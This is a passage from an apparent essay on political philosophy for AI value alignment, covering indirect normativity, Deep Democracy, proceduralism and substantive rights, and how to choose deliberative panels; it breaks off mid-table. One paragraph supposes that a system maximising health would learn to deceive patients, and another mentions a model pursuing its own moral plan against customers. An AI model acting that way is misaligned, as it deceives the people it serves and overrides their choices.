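Yudkowsky described his dynamic in what he called poetic terms, but Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wanted a definition precise enough to serve as a machine's goal. He does not think his definition solves the problem of controlling AI, but he claims that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

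The goal is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The definition has four steps:

1. Take one person and define a mathematical model of their brain, for example the simplest model that fits recordings of how they respond to things.
2. Describe a hypothetical environment in which the modelled person has powerful computers and centuries to reflect on what is good.
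3. Let $U$ be the utility function that this person would write down at the end.
4. Have the AI choose the action $a$ with the highest expected value of $U$.

Nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post that outlines and criticises the proposal, compares it to defining a number as the count of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. That definition picks out exactly one number, though computing it is another matter. An AI can similarly have beliefs about $U$ without knowing it. If it considers several functions $U_1, U_2, \dots$ that the person might write down, it can calculate

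$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] = \sum_i P(U = U_i)\, U_i(a)$$

This resembles maximising expected choiceworthiness, except that the AI must estimate the probability that a particular person would write a particular thing, whereas the ethicist had to estimate the probability that a moral theory is true. There is a fact about what the person would write even if there are no moral truths. Some of these predictions are easy, and Yudkowsky says of Fred that a man who has never seen a paperclip still would not want a machine to cover the solar system with them.

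The blog post objects that engineers would settle moral questions by choosing details of the model. For example, they would have to decide whether the simulated person feels hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes people care about others. Engineers would also have to decide how many years the simulation runs, and nobody has useful intuitions about that number, even after thousands of years of moral thought. If such choices change what the person writes, the AI might pursue a function close to the right one and still do something very different from what the right one recommends. A defender can reply that any careful thinker would eventually reach the same $U$. The blogger considers this possible but too uncertain to bet the future on.

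Giving one person this position is also hard to justify. The blogger calls the result a "philosopher-sovereign" and prefers Yudkowsky's version because it has a more democratic flavour.

### Why not write a list

Bostrom argues for indirection because if a superintelligence gained a decisive advantage over everyone else, its values would shape humanity's future, and a mistake in them might be permanent. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 13*, a 2020 blog post of notes on his 2014 book, quotes him as saying that "we may not know what we truly want" or what is in our interest. Knowt's *The Need for Indirect Normativity*, a set of study notes on the same chapter, records his worry that designers are foolish, ignorant and narrow-minded. Indirect normativity lets the machine do much of the hard thinking while keeping its conclusions based on deeper human values.

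Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* similarly imagines that the ancient Greeks had built such a machine. If they had given it their own values, later generations would have had to live by them. They could not have told it to compute what is "right" either, because a program needs a question it can compute. A present-day team that wrote in a definition of "liberal democratic values" would have the same problem as the Greeks if it later wanted to change the definition slightly.

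Yudkowsky adds that a list of ten principles leaves out nearly everything, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. A machine that followed all ten perfectly would still sacrifice anything not on the list, for example by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty.

Yudkowsky also argues from fairness. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American in their position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they might instead tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate beyond his own errors and to include the whole world. Yudkowsky takes this advice himself. Like Rawls's veil of ignorance, the exercise stops people from recommending their own side.

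These arguments are strongest for a machine that nobody can correct later, and weaker for an assistant that its developer can retrain. Ignorance is also a reason to doubt one's choice of procedure. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final results.

### Deep Democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) is more concerned with including everyone's values than with improving them. He proposes aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". A person's value function covers everything she cares about and how much. John has in mind the ideal behind methods such as quadratic voting and bargaining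 theory, not elections as Western countries now hold them. Quadratic voting lets people buy extra votes on an issue at a rising price, and bargaining theory studies what compromises people with different aims would accept.

John addresses someone who wants the long-term future to go well by her own values. She could try to align AGI to those values, but other people may be the ones building it, and imposing her values on everyone would be coercive. If many people tried this, their race to finish first would also destroy a great deal of value. John thinks the next best option is an agreement that gives everyone a say. Nobody gets the whole future, but even someone with very unusual values gets part of it, which she might not under majority rule.

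John's other main argument is *moral hedging*, or protection against the possibility that a mistaken moral theory controls everything. Suppose there are ten moral views and only one recognises what matters most. If all the resources go to one view picked at random, the right view has a 10% chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. If the resources are split equally, it is certain to get a tenth. He adds that value might follow a *power law*, with a few things astronomically more valuable than everything else. In that case, giving every view a share makes it likely that the future contains at least some of those things.

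If value grows in proportion to resources, the argument for hedging fails for someone who is indifferent to risk, because a certain tenth and a 10% chance of everything have the same expected value. A powerful person with a 30% chance of taking control, who would get only a tenth under the agreement, can expect to gain from a contest unless it destroys at least two thirds of what there is to win. In these cases John needs his argument from cooperation, which works only if the contest would be very wasteful or if others would punish those who start it.

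A commenter replying to John's post on the Effective Altruism Forum asks who would make this choice. An individual who takes other people's behaviour as given does best if her AI pursues what she cares about. A company mostly sells models that carry out ordinary instructions, and customers would stop using a model that kept pursuing its own moral plan. An executive who controlled a single dominant AI really would face the choice, but the commenter thinks she should give up that power rather than keep it and make it democratic.

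This is a good objection to treating "what should we align AGI to?" as a single decision that someone will deliberately make. It is weaker against procedures for choosing a particular assistant's principles, since developers already write such principles.

The commenter also finds Deep Democracy underspecified. Hardly anyone would object to a process that responds to everybody's values, but any particular system must make trade-offs, as the voting paradoxes show. If one person says an issue matters a million times more than others think it does, there is no neutral way to decide how much extra weight to give her.

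Finally, the commenter doubts that aggregating preferences requires a central process with a monopoly on force. States usually prefer compromise to war without a world government forcing them to, and trade already directs resources to what people want. Trade gives the rich more influence, so the commenter suggests redistribution and accepts that voting may be valuable where people without resources would otherwise have no voice. But trade also does little for people who aren't party to it, such as the pedestrian in front of someone else's self-driving car. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes another risk of decentralisation, that unrestricted access to very powerful systems would let people cause massive, irreversible harm. It recommends combining democratic centralisation with democratic decentralisation.

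### When the order of learning matters

An ideal procedure gives one answer only if people would end up with the same values however they got there. Suppose Ann and Ben have to decide whether an AI assistant should help the son plan his mother's journey. Each starts undecided, with a score of 0, and a positive score favours helping. They will both learn that relatives have pressed some patients into an assisted death, which counts for -2, and that some patients who could not travel died in severe pain, which counts for +2. Each gives full weight to the fact they learn first and half weight to the second, because by then they have begun to form a view and are slower to accept evidence against it.

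| Ann learns first | Ben learns first | Ann's score | Ben's score | Extrapolated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Pressure | -1 | -1 | Decline |
| Pain | Pain | +1 | +1 | Help |
| Pressure | Pain | -1 | +1 | No agreement |

In all three rows, Ann and Ben end up knowing the same facts. In the first two rows they also agree with each other, but their answer in one row is the opposite of their answer in the other. Coherence therefore doesn't show that the result is independent of the order the programmers chose.

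Giving the second fact half weight may be a mistake that Ann and Ben would correct if they thought better. But some experiences change what a person cares about without any error in reasoning. A woman who nurses a dying parent and then reads moral philosophy may come to different conclusions from one who reads the philosophy first, and it is unclear which of them an ideal procedure should follow. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants successful hunts and to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. Much of the difference between them presumably comes from what each happened to learn.

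Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He would count unpredictable outcomes as spread and have the machine leave the options open. It would therefore return no answer when comparing the first two rows. That is honest, but the developer still has to decide what the assistant tells the son. Yudkowsky would also let programmers try a few plausible definitions of what humanity wants until one gives a coherent result. With Ann and Ben, the search could end at either row, depending on which order the programmers tried first.

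An actual panel has the same problem, since somebody has to decide which witness speaks first. But the convener can split the members into two groups, reverse the order for one group and see whether the votes differ. With an ideal procedure, the programmers can only compare two predictions, and they have no real outcome to test them against.

### Errors, accountability, speed and consent

The ideal procedure is meant to correct errors that a panel would share with the rest of its society, such as accepting slavery. Yudkowsky's dynamic would predict which practices people will later regret and change the rules in advance. This works only if its predictions are right. As a safeguard, he considers a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and could only approve or reject it. But a judge from 1800 who saw the United States in 2000 might have rejected it out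 of horror at interracial marriage. The judge may be unable to tell real moral progress from a bad prediction, and so could veto either.

Actual procedures are better than ideal ones at correcting ordinary errors. If the panel's decision leads the assistant to give dangerous advice to someone under pressure from her family, she or her doctor can complain, and another panel can review what happened. This works only if the damage is reversible and someone keeps convening panels.

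Accountability is also easier when real people decide. Critics can ask who chose the witnesses, read what they told the panel and question its members. If a developer says that its rule is what informed people would want, critics have only a prediction to examine. Yudkowsky would make scrutiny harder still, because he thinks the machine would hurt people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning. He wants humanity to develop its own philosophies instead of asking its extrapolated volition for them. He is much stricter with humans, and says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to interfere in each other's lives. A company that estimates the public's idealised values is in much the same position as the politician.

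In theory, the ideal procedure could be faster, because a capable enough machine could estimate the result of a century of reflection without waiting a century. The son could get an answer at once, while a panel might need months. But a quick estimate is useful only if it is reliable, and nobody can run the ideal procedure to check it. Actual procedures are slow, but people can carry them out now. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, count Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as initial steps.

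An ideal procedure involves no consent. Fred would have agreed to take box B and would probably be grateful for it, but he did not agree. This hardly matters for a diamond, but it matters more if a machine overrules the mother's stated wish because it predicts that she would have changed her mind after ten years of reflection. Under Schuster and Kilov's distinction, a good estimate of what people would want on reflection gives them a moral-epistemic reason to accept a rule, but not the political reason that comes from having had a say. Tech Policy Press' *To make sure AI advances democracy first ask who does it serve* takes the political view, holding that democracy gets its legitimacy from how people decide and not from what they decide. Yudkowsky says that his own procedure would have no moral authority and that he would not have to change his opinions to match its result.

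Only the members of a panel have actually consented. The thousands of people not chosen in the lottery have not agreed to anything, so the convener still has to explain why 100 adults may decide for them.

### From indirect normativity to democracy

Indirect normativity does not imply that the public should decide a machine's values, though people who find it arrogant for a developer to write them in often conclude this. Pablo's example of indirect normativity involves only one rational agent under idealised conditions. In Christiano's version, a single person's reflection determines the goal for everyone. Yudkowsky includes all of humanity, but nobody casts a vote. He thinks direct voting is a bad idea as long as people's decisions differ from their volitions, and he expects his procedure to turn into direct voting once people are wise enough for the two to match. A reader who accepts his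 argument therefore has a reason to distrust the votes of people as they are now.

A democratic procedure also may not reveal what anyone would want on reflection. If the 100 adults had to choose a box for Fred and shared his false belief, they would vote for A. The panel on assisted dying learns more about the subject than most people know, but it meets for only a few days, hears particular witnesses in a particular order, and its members have not become the people they wish to be.

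To get from one to the other, a democrat has to add that everyone affected should count, and that nobody should count for more because they built the machine. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers shouldn't count for more, but others may not accept that everyone's preferences should count. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI should be aligned with human preferences at all, and mention sociopaths and sadists.

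What else the democrat needs depends on why she wants a vote. If she thinks people are entitled to take part in decisions that bind them, she needs the argument from coercion or something like it. She can then defend the panel even if it often misses what people would want on reflection, and she doesn't need most of the theory of idealised values. If she wants the vote as evidence of what people would want on reflection, she has to show that deliberation moves people towards conclusions they would still endorse after learning more, and that the panel gets closer to those conclusions than an expert's or a machine's estimate would. She also needs some assurance that people can correct the panel's mistakes before the mistakes do lasting harm.

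Neither defence guarantees that the result will treat a minority decently. Yudkowsky says his dynamic does not rule out the real possibility that 80% of humanity would form one coherent group and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten.

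## Setting limits the procedure may not cross

A convener that follows Yudkowsky in leaving out a bill of rights has to accept whatever a majority decides. Suppose the 100 adults vote 70 to 30 that the assistant may explain foreign laws on assisted dying, but must refuse anyone who mentions a disability and refer them to a counsellor. The majority heard a witness describe how relatives had pressed a disabled man to think of himself as a burden, and it wants to protect people like him. Most of the 15 disabled members vote against the rule because they think a disabled adult can read about a foreign law as safely as anyone else. Nobody bribed or silenced a member, and the count was correct.

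A *substantive limit* is a right or prohibition that the procedure may not override, such as a right to equal treatment regardless of disability. If the convener had set this limit beforehand, it could reject the panel's rule. But the convener would then have written a particular value into the system, and the 70 members could fairly ask why that value was exempt from the vote.

### Whether a fair process is enough

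*Pure proceduralists* hold that a fair process is all that makes a result legitimate, as in a lottery. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued for a similar view, and Joshua Cohen sets out and criticises his argument in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994). Hampshire argued that liberals and conservatives will always judge the fairness of an outcome differently, but both can recognise that the contest was fair. He concluded that a society with many moralities can hope to agree on democratic procedures, but not on what justice requires beyond them.

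Some American legal scholars, including John Hart Ely and Bruce Ackerman, read the US Constitution as a design for making decisions democratically, in which voting and political speech are more fundamental than religious liberty. Cohen points out that on this reading an amendment making Christianity the official religion would be valid.

Cohen replies that if deep moral disagreement rules out agreement on rights, it should rule out agreement on procedures as well. He imagines a religious minority whose members say that a fair procedure is one that yields fair outcomes, so an unfair outcome shows that the procedure was unfair too. The disabled members could say the same about a panel in which 85 other people decide what they may ask. If people can nevertheless agree on a procedure, they can agree on some rights. Cohen stresses that this claim is conditional, and he notes that a nihilist could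 accept the parallel between procedures and rights and conclude that people will agree on neither.

Hampshire still seems right that people agree on procedures more easily than on principles. People who disagree about abortion usually accept the same election result, though no principle about abortion would satisfy them all. This is a reason to expect less agreement on rights than on procedures, but it doesn't show that a fair vote can make any result acceptable.

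Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, asks why a group that cares only about fairness would vote. Flipping a coin gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result, namely none, and costs much less than a panel. Estlund calls a procedure *fully anonymous* if its result would stay the same whatever the people involved were like. A coin flip is fully anonymous, but a majority vote is not, because its result depends on what people choose. So anyone who prefers the vote already believes that results should reflect people's choices, which is a standard for results that goes beyond fairness.

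Estlund's own view, *epistemic proceduralism*, is that a democratic decision binds people partly because the procedure tends to decide well. His model is the jury trial. When a jury convicts an innocent man after a proper trial, the jailer still may not release him, but it is hard to see why a jailer should respect a verdict drawn from a hat. Similarly, if a law taxes a citizen somewhat more than is just, she still has to pay, provided that objections were heard and answered before the law passed. The procedure has to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all *qualified* points of view can accept, but it need not be the most accurate one available. The belief that one's own race should rule others does not qualify, so its holders have no veto.

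On this account, the rule about disabled users might bind the developer even if it is unjust. Estlund says there must be limits to such obligations but does not try to say what they are. He does say that it would normally be deeply unjust to let the public decide by majority vote the order in which the army conscripts people. The panel's decision resembles this case, since most of those who voted for the rule will never be refused anything because of it.

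### Rights as part of democracy

Some theorists argue that democracy already contains the rights that seem to restrict it. In *Between Facts and Norms*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a law is legitimate only if those affected could agree to it in a free and reasoned discussion. People cannot take part in such a discussion if they fear arrest for what they say or have no private life in which to form opinions. So individual liberties are conditions of self-government. But citizens also have to work out together what these liberties cover. Logos' *Habermas’s Case for Democracy* uses Habermas's term, the "co-originality" of public and private autonomy, meaning that neither comes before the other.

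Estlund objects that Habermas does not rely only on procedure. Whether people *could* agree to a law in an ideal discussion is hypothetical, so the law can pass or fail this test whatever discussion actually took place. In effect, Habermas limits actual procedures by an ideal one, and somebody has to estimate what the ideal one would allow. His argument also protects some rights better than others. To argue against the rule before the next panel, disabled people clearly need free speech, but it's less clear that they need an AI assistant to tell them about a foreign clinic.

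*Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy* (Cohen, 1996) gets further by requiring a democratic decision to rest on reasons that others can accept as free and equal citizens. A believer may regard worship as an obligation that outweighs almost everything else, so others can't reasonably expect her to accept their reasons for forbidding it. Religious liberty is therefore part of democracy, although elections could run without it. A disabled user could argue in the same way. The majority would refuse her because someone might be pressing her to die, but the assistant answers a frail man of 85 who may face the same pressure.

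Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson also build substantive principles into democracy in *Deliberative Democracy Beyond Process* (2002). They argue that people who owe each other justifications also owe each other basic liberty and fair opportunity, as well as a fair vote. They answer the charge that this imposes a theory on citizens by saying that all their principles, including the procedural ones, are provisional, so later deliberation can revise them. This is a good answer for someone who fears imposition, but it is less reassuring to the disabled members, who want to know whether they will still have the right next year.

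### Who decides disputes about rights

Someone must also decide what a right covers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that democracy requires a community to treat every citizen as an equal member. In his view, a court does not make the community less democratic when it strikes down a law that denies citizens this equal treatment, because the majority was never democratically entitled to pass it. He also did not think it fair to make the majority the final judge of its own powers.

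Jeremy Waldron replied that citizens disagree about rights in good faith, just as they disagree about policies. Judges disagree about rights too, and courts settle those disagreements by a vote, sometimes five to four. Giving a court the last word therefore replaces a vote among millions, or their representatives, with a vote among nine judges. Any final authority that decides everyone's rights also decides its own, so the worry about being judge in one's own case applies to courts as well.

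Waldron made this argument for societies with well-functioning democratic institutions and a general commitment to rights. A panel convened by a company has no opposition party, and nobody can vote its members out. His reasons for trusting a legislature therefore apply much less to such a panel, especially when it makes decisions about a small group.

Neither side's theory of democracy settles who should enforce the limits. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms*, a review of Habermas's book, notes that his procedural theory does not rule out courts that review laws, and that Dworkin's substantive theory does not require them. A developer that adopts a right to equal treatment must also decide whether its own lawyers, an outside board or a second panel will judge the rule about disabled users. If its lawyers judge it, the company can use the right as an excuse to discard decisions it dislikes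 for other reasons.

### The bootstrapping problem

The panel's own rules also depend on values. Its members have equal votes, the lottery is meant to include the people affected, and nobody may threaten a member. If a democratic decision gives these values their authority, the people making that decision must already have applied them. Steingrüber and Baum call this the *bootstrapping problem*, the difficulty of justifying the procedures that are supposed to provide the justification.

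Constitutional theorists have studied the same regress. Zurn (2010) presents Frank Michelman's version in *The Logic of Legitimacy*. A constitutional convention needs rules about who may attend and how they vote. If only democratic approval can make those rules legitimate, people must have approved them in an earlier vote. That vote also needed rules, and so on without end.

Zurn, drawing partly on Waldron, argues that a developer cannot stop the regress with a list of rights that doesn't depend on any vote. For example, the legal theorist Randy Barnett bases legitimacy on natural rights to property, freedom of contract, self-defence, first possession and restitution, but someone who believes in a right to health care will ask why it isn't on the list. So the regress gives the developer no reason to abandon the panel and write the rules itself, since it would have to justify its own authority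 to do so.

Defenders of procedures sometimes answer that the values their procedures rely on are thin and widely shared. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody should threaten a panel member, but agreeing on whom the lottery should include is harder. The mother in the assisted-dying case has never used the assistant, and other affected people may live in countries where the company doesn't sell it. Steingrüber and Baum add that some of those affected may reasonably reject the assumptions behind any particular procedure. And if wide agreement exempts a value from the vote, a ban on torture should be exempt too, which pure proceduralists cannot accept. Estlund avoids requiring everyone's agreement by counting only qualified points of view. But he gives no general test for which views qualify and relies on moral convictions that seem plausible in each case, so he breaks the circle by starting from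 a moral commitment.

Habermas's more ambitious answer is that anyone who argues has already accepted the values. Suppose the majority announced, "We convinced ourselves that the rule is right by keeping the disabled members out of the room." The statement undermines itself, because being convinced by reasons is different from never hearing the objections. This is a good argument against people who falsely claim to have reasoned fairly, but not against someone who would rather bargain or use force than argue. It also doesn't establish a right to an equal vote, since a parent can argue sincerely with a ten-year-old about bedtime and still make the decision. *Substance and Procedure in Discourse Ethics and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), a dissertation sympathetic to Habermas's programme, argues that the programme's defenders must make explicit how it depends on solidarity, equality and freedom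 if they want to explain why deliberation is obligatory. That seems right, and if so, the procedure doesn't supply its own values.

A third answer is that the first rules only have to be good enough, because the procedure can revise them. Zurn defends a version of this. He prefers to treat legitimacy as a *regulative ideal*, which a political system approaches over time but never fully reaches. The regress depends on a *threshold* conception, in which a system is either legitimate or not, depending on whether it meets fixed conditions such as having the right origin. If legitimacy comes in degrees, a flawed first panel can begin a process that later panels improve.

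People whom the first rules exclude have no vote on whether to admit them. If only paying subscribers could sit on the first panel, they would decide whether to admit anyone else. Zurn's main example is the United States, where the delegates of 1787 ignored the amendment procedure then in force and enslaved people had no say in ratification. The Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments, which ended slavery and promised equal protection, followed a civil war, and the political steps that produced them were arguably illegal too, though scholars dispute this. If those steps were illegal, the most important correction to the original rules did not come from following them.

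None of these answers justifies a procedure without assuming some values. A convener can still state which values its rules depend on and defend them as values. The third answer also gives the convener a reason to forbid any decision that would stop later panels from revising the rules.

### The case for a substantive floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want AI to meet certain standards whatever people prefer. They support transparent public participation but share Gabriel's worry that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child. In some countries most adults think so, and a panel from one of those countries might tell an assistant to recommend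 physical punishment.

Kazeev and Phan propose a *floor* with four parts. An AI system should aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it can adapt to its users, both in conventions such as language and in trade-offs such as growth against conservation. Kazeev and Phan chose these four parts because a developer can test each against an external benchmark without asking what a population prefers. The developer can check accuracy against reality, competence against the results of the system's advice, and honesty against the system's own estimates. The benchmark for lawfulness is whether people apply rules predictably.

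The constraints apply even when breaking them would produce better results. Patients may follow a treatment more faithfully if they overestimate its benefits, so a system that maximised health alone would learn to deceive them. The constraints allow the system to choose what to emphasise, as a tactful doctor does, but not to lie. It may also write a persuasive sales pitch, but not invent a customer's testimonial. If a law requires it to omit something, it should omit as little as the law allows and disclose the omission where it can. If a law compels it to state a falsehood, no lawful answer satisfies the constraints, and the developer has to obey the law or leave the market.

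However, this floor forbids less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. An assistant that openly refuses disabled users and refers them to a counsellor does not lie. By their own account, refusing a request satisfies every constraint and only makes the assistant less competent. They also count a disagreement as a legitimate trade-off if no external benchmark settles it and both sides are compatible with the floor, and they say that values about gender roles have no such benchmark. Much discrimination could pass that test. Accuracy can stop an assistant from recommending that parents hit their children, because there is evidence of harm. Kazeev and Phan also want to stop it from endorsing caste segregation, but that seems to require a right to equal treatment, which is not among the floor's four parts.

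A proceduralist will also ask who chose the floor. Kazeev and Phan grant that relying on external benchmarks is a choice made within a tradition, but reply that people who work on alignment already accept it in practice. Those people are a tiny fraction of the people affected. Estlund asks anyone who infers authority from expertise, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a better-informed spectator is not entitled to pass sentence even when a jury convicts the wrong person.

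Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities challenge it. They think this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. But someone has to rule on the challenges. If the developer does, the communities can do no more than complain, whereas giving a panel that power would make the floor itself subject to a procedure.

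The best defence of accuracy and honesty may be that procedures need them. Kazeev and Phan argue that Yudkowsky's dynamic presupposes accuracy and competence, since it depends on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The same reasoning applies to actual panels. If members rely on assistants that mislead them about the foreign law, their vote is poor evidence of anything. A proceduralist can therefore accept this part of the floor as a condition of good deliberation.

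### Four designs for limits

A convener can set no limits, protect only the procedure, also protect a short list of basic rights, or let a supermajority revise that list. The table applies these four designs to the panel's rule and to a second proposal, which would bar disabled people from later panels. It assumes that 70 of the 100 members support each proposal, that the list includes a right to equal treatment, and that the reviewer thinks both proposals breach that right.

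| Design | Refusing disabled users | Barring disabled people from later panels |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limits that protect the procedure | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Fixed list of basic rights | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| List that 75 members can revise | Forbidden unless five more members agree to revise the list | Forbidden unless five more members agree to revise the list |

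If the procedure has no limits, the disabled members' only remedy is to persuade a later panel, and the majority can prevent that by excluding them. Few theorists defend this design. Even the pure proceduralists whom Gutmann and Thompson criticise would protect the conditions of a fair process, such as free political speech.

Limits that protect the procedure rule out the exclusion. Estlund describes a society that votes by a perfectly democratic procedure to disenfranchise women. The decision is made democratically but undermines future democratic decisions, so even someone who values only the procedure can reject it. The rule about refusing disabled users is a harder case. Disabled members of the next panel might argue that they need the same information as everyone else to prepare. That's plausible, but people also deliberate badly when they are hungry, ill or afraid of losing their homes.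 If the convener protects everything that helps people take part, it will end up with a long list of rights presented only as protections for the procedure.

A fixed list of rights openly protects people from decisions that leave the procedure intact, but it works here only because of what the table assumes. The majority could argue that the rule treats people equally according to their need for protection, and could cite a right to life if the list contained one. A different reviewer might agree. The convener may also have left out the right that the next minority needs, and a list written for one technology, such as the proposed neurorights, could have the same gap. Screening out prejudiced votes beforehand would do little to help the disabled members, since most of the majority meant well.

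Fixing a list permanently can also preserve an injustice. Cohen mentions that the German constitution bars amendments to some substantive rights. But Zurn finds three provisions in the original US Constitution that were impossible to amend in theory or in practice, all of which helped maintain the slave states' power. One protected the international slave trade for twenty years, another fixed how a certain tax would count enslaved people, and the third concerned each state's seats in the Senate. A convener that makes its list unchangeable has to be confident that it isn't protecting a similar injustice.

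Letting a supermajority revise the list reduces this danger, but a minority's protection then depends on the threshold and on how many allies it has. If a change needs 75 of 100 votes, any 26 members can block it. The 15 disabled members need 11 allies, and they have enough, since 30 people voted against the rule. If a change needs only 67 votes, the 70 members can remove the right and then pass their rule. A group of five with no allies cannot protect itself at any threshold up to 95. High thresholds also make mistakes harder to correct, since at 75 votes, 26 members can keep a bad provision in place. This makes the first version of the list very important, and the convener writes it before the panel has met.

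A convener can combine these designs by letting no vote change the limits that protect the procedure and letting a supermajority revise the other rights. For an assistant that a developer can retrain, this seems better than any of the four alone, because it allows later correction without letting an ordinary majority revise a minority's rights. Changing the supermajority threshold must require the same supermajority. Otherwise the 70 members could lower the threshold from 75 to 67 by a simple majority, remove the right to equal treatment, and pass their rule.

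## Choosing participants and running the deliberation

The 15 disabled members can protect their rights only because they are on the panel and have allies there. If the convener had invited 100 paying subscribers, or if the lottery had seated nine disabled people instead of 15, the same voting rules might have led to a different result. So the convener has to decide whose views count, then persuade some of those people to take part.

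### Who has standing

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020; not the Baum who writes with Steingrüber) lists three choices that anyone basing an AI system's values on society's views must make: whose views to include (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because its answer would depend on whose views it consulted, how it measured them and how it combined them.

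Seth Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They want to arrive sooner, but everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. He cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car, which adds up to a very large amount of energy across all the cars in the world. If the car learns only from its passengers, nobody else has standing in the decision about how fast it drives.

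AI assistants also affect people who don't use them. If the assistant starts helping people plan assisted deaths abroad, more patients will travel to countries where clinics accept foreigners. Doctors and residents there may want a say in whether the assistant should help, but a lottery that draws participants only from countries where the company sells the product could leave them out.

About a quarter of living people are under 15. Elections exclude them because they lack experience and judgement, and their parents usually look after their interests. But parents don't always share their children's views. For example, young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Seth Baum also asks whether to exclude violent and antisocial people. A convener who wants to exclude them has to define who counts as violent or antisocial, and past definitions of madness now look badly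 mistaken.

Future people cannot answer a questionnaire, so somebody has to speak for them. A convener could tell five of the 100 members to vote as they think people born after 2100 would want. Those five would be guessing, and it is unclear why there should be five. If seats were proportional to population, proxies for future people might fill almost the whole panel.

Animals raise a similar problem. Seth Baum imagines robots that run a livestock farm and learn their values only from its managers. These robots might treat the animals worse than human workers do, since the workers at least feel some sympathy. If the robots also learned from the animals, they might reduce the cruelty or conclude that they should set the animals free. Advanced AI systems could also have a claim to standing, but anyone can copy them, so they could outnumber humans. Baum thinks excluding them only for that reason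 would arguably be unjust, and compares it to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority.

In some of these cases, a convener can have the panel consider someone's interests without giving them a vote. A cow has interests but presumably no opinion about farming policy, so a witness could describe its interests to the panel and the members could decide how much they matter. This avoids guessing how a cow would vote, but it protects the cow only if the members care about it.

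Seth Baum concludes that these choices weaken the case for following society's views, since designers cannot avoid making ethical decisions of their own. He adds that someone who writes in fixed values must also decide whether animals and future people count, and that this decision may matter more than the choice between fixed values and society's views. He is right that a convener can't be neutral about who has standing, but deciding to admit residents of the clinic's country doesn't settle whether the assistant should help the son.

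### The boundary problem

Letting people vote on who counts raises the bootstrapping problem again, because that vote needs an electorate too. Political theorists call this version the *boundary problem*. Seth Baum points out that in the United States and other countries, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Suppose 1,000 subscribers and 500 affected non-subscribers disagree about whether to let non-subscribers take part. Among the subscribers, 600 are against and 400 in favour, and all 500 non-subscribers are in favour. If only subscribers vote, the result is 600 to 400 for excluding non-subscribers. If everyone votes, it is 900 to 600 for including them. Each electorate approves its own membership, so neither vote can show which electorate was the right one.

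A common answer is the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. This would include the mother and the doctors at the clinic. But who is affected depends on what the panel can decide. People who live near the clinic are hardly affected if the panel can only decide whether the assistant may explain foreign law, but they are affected much more if it can also let the assistant book appointments. So whoever sets the agenda also partly determines who gets a say.

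Another answer is to include only the people who must follow the rule. That works fairly well for a law, which applies to the residents of a territory, but for the assistant it would include the son and leave out his mother. Neither principle gives the convener a complete list, so the convener has to start with some group, publish the reasons for choosing it, and give people outside the group a way to challenge those reasons.

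### Open participation, surveys and lotteries

The simplest way to consult people is to let anyone take part. An open consultation on assisted dying would probably attract bereaved relatives, religious organisations and disability campaigners, some of whom know things that a random member of the public would not. But it would attract few people who are busy or have no strong opinion, and an organised group could send thousands of supporters. The number of people on each side would therefore be poor evidence of what the population thinks.

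An opinion survey can reach a more typical sample, and asking thousands of people costs little. But most will answer without having learned much about the subject, and the result can depend on how the researchers measure opinions. Seth Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. A self-driving car programmed to match her driving record would go faster than one programmed to match her answers to a questionnaire. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones, in which annual discount rates ranged from -6% (the future matters more than the present) to infinity (the future does not matter at all).

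A lottery for a mini-public gives up the survey's large sample so that a small group has time to learn and discuss. If a simple lottery draws $n$ people from a large population, and a group makes up a share $s$ of that population, the probability that the lottery picks nobody from the group is

$$P(\text{nobody}) = (1-s)^n$$

If a group forms 2% of the population, the chance that a randomly selected panel of 100 includes none of its members is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. There is also a 27% chance that the panel includes exactly one, who would have to speak for the whole group.

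| Panel size | Chance of nobody from a 2% group | Chance of nobody from a 0.5% group |
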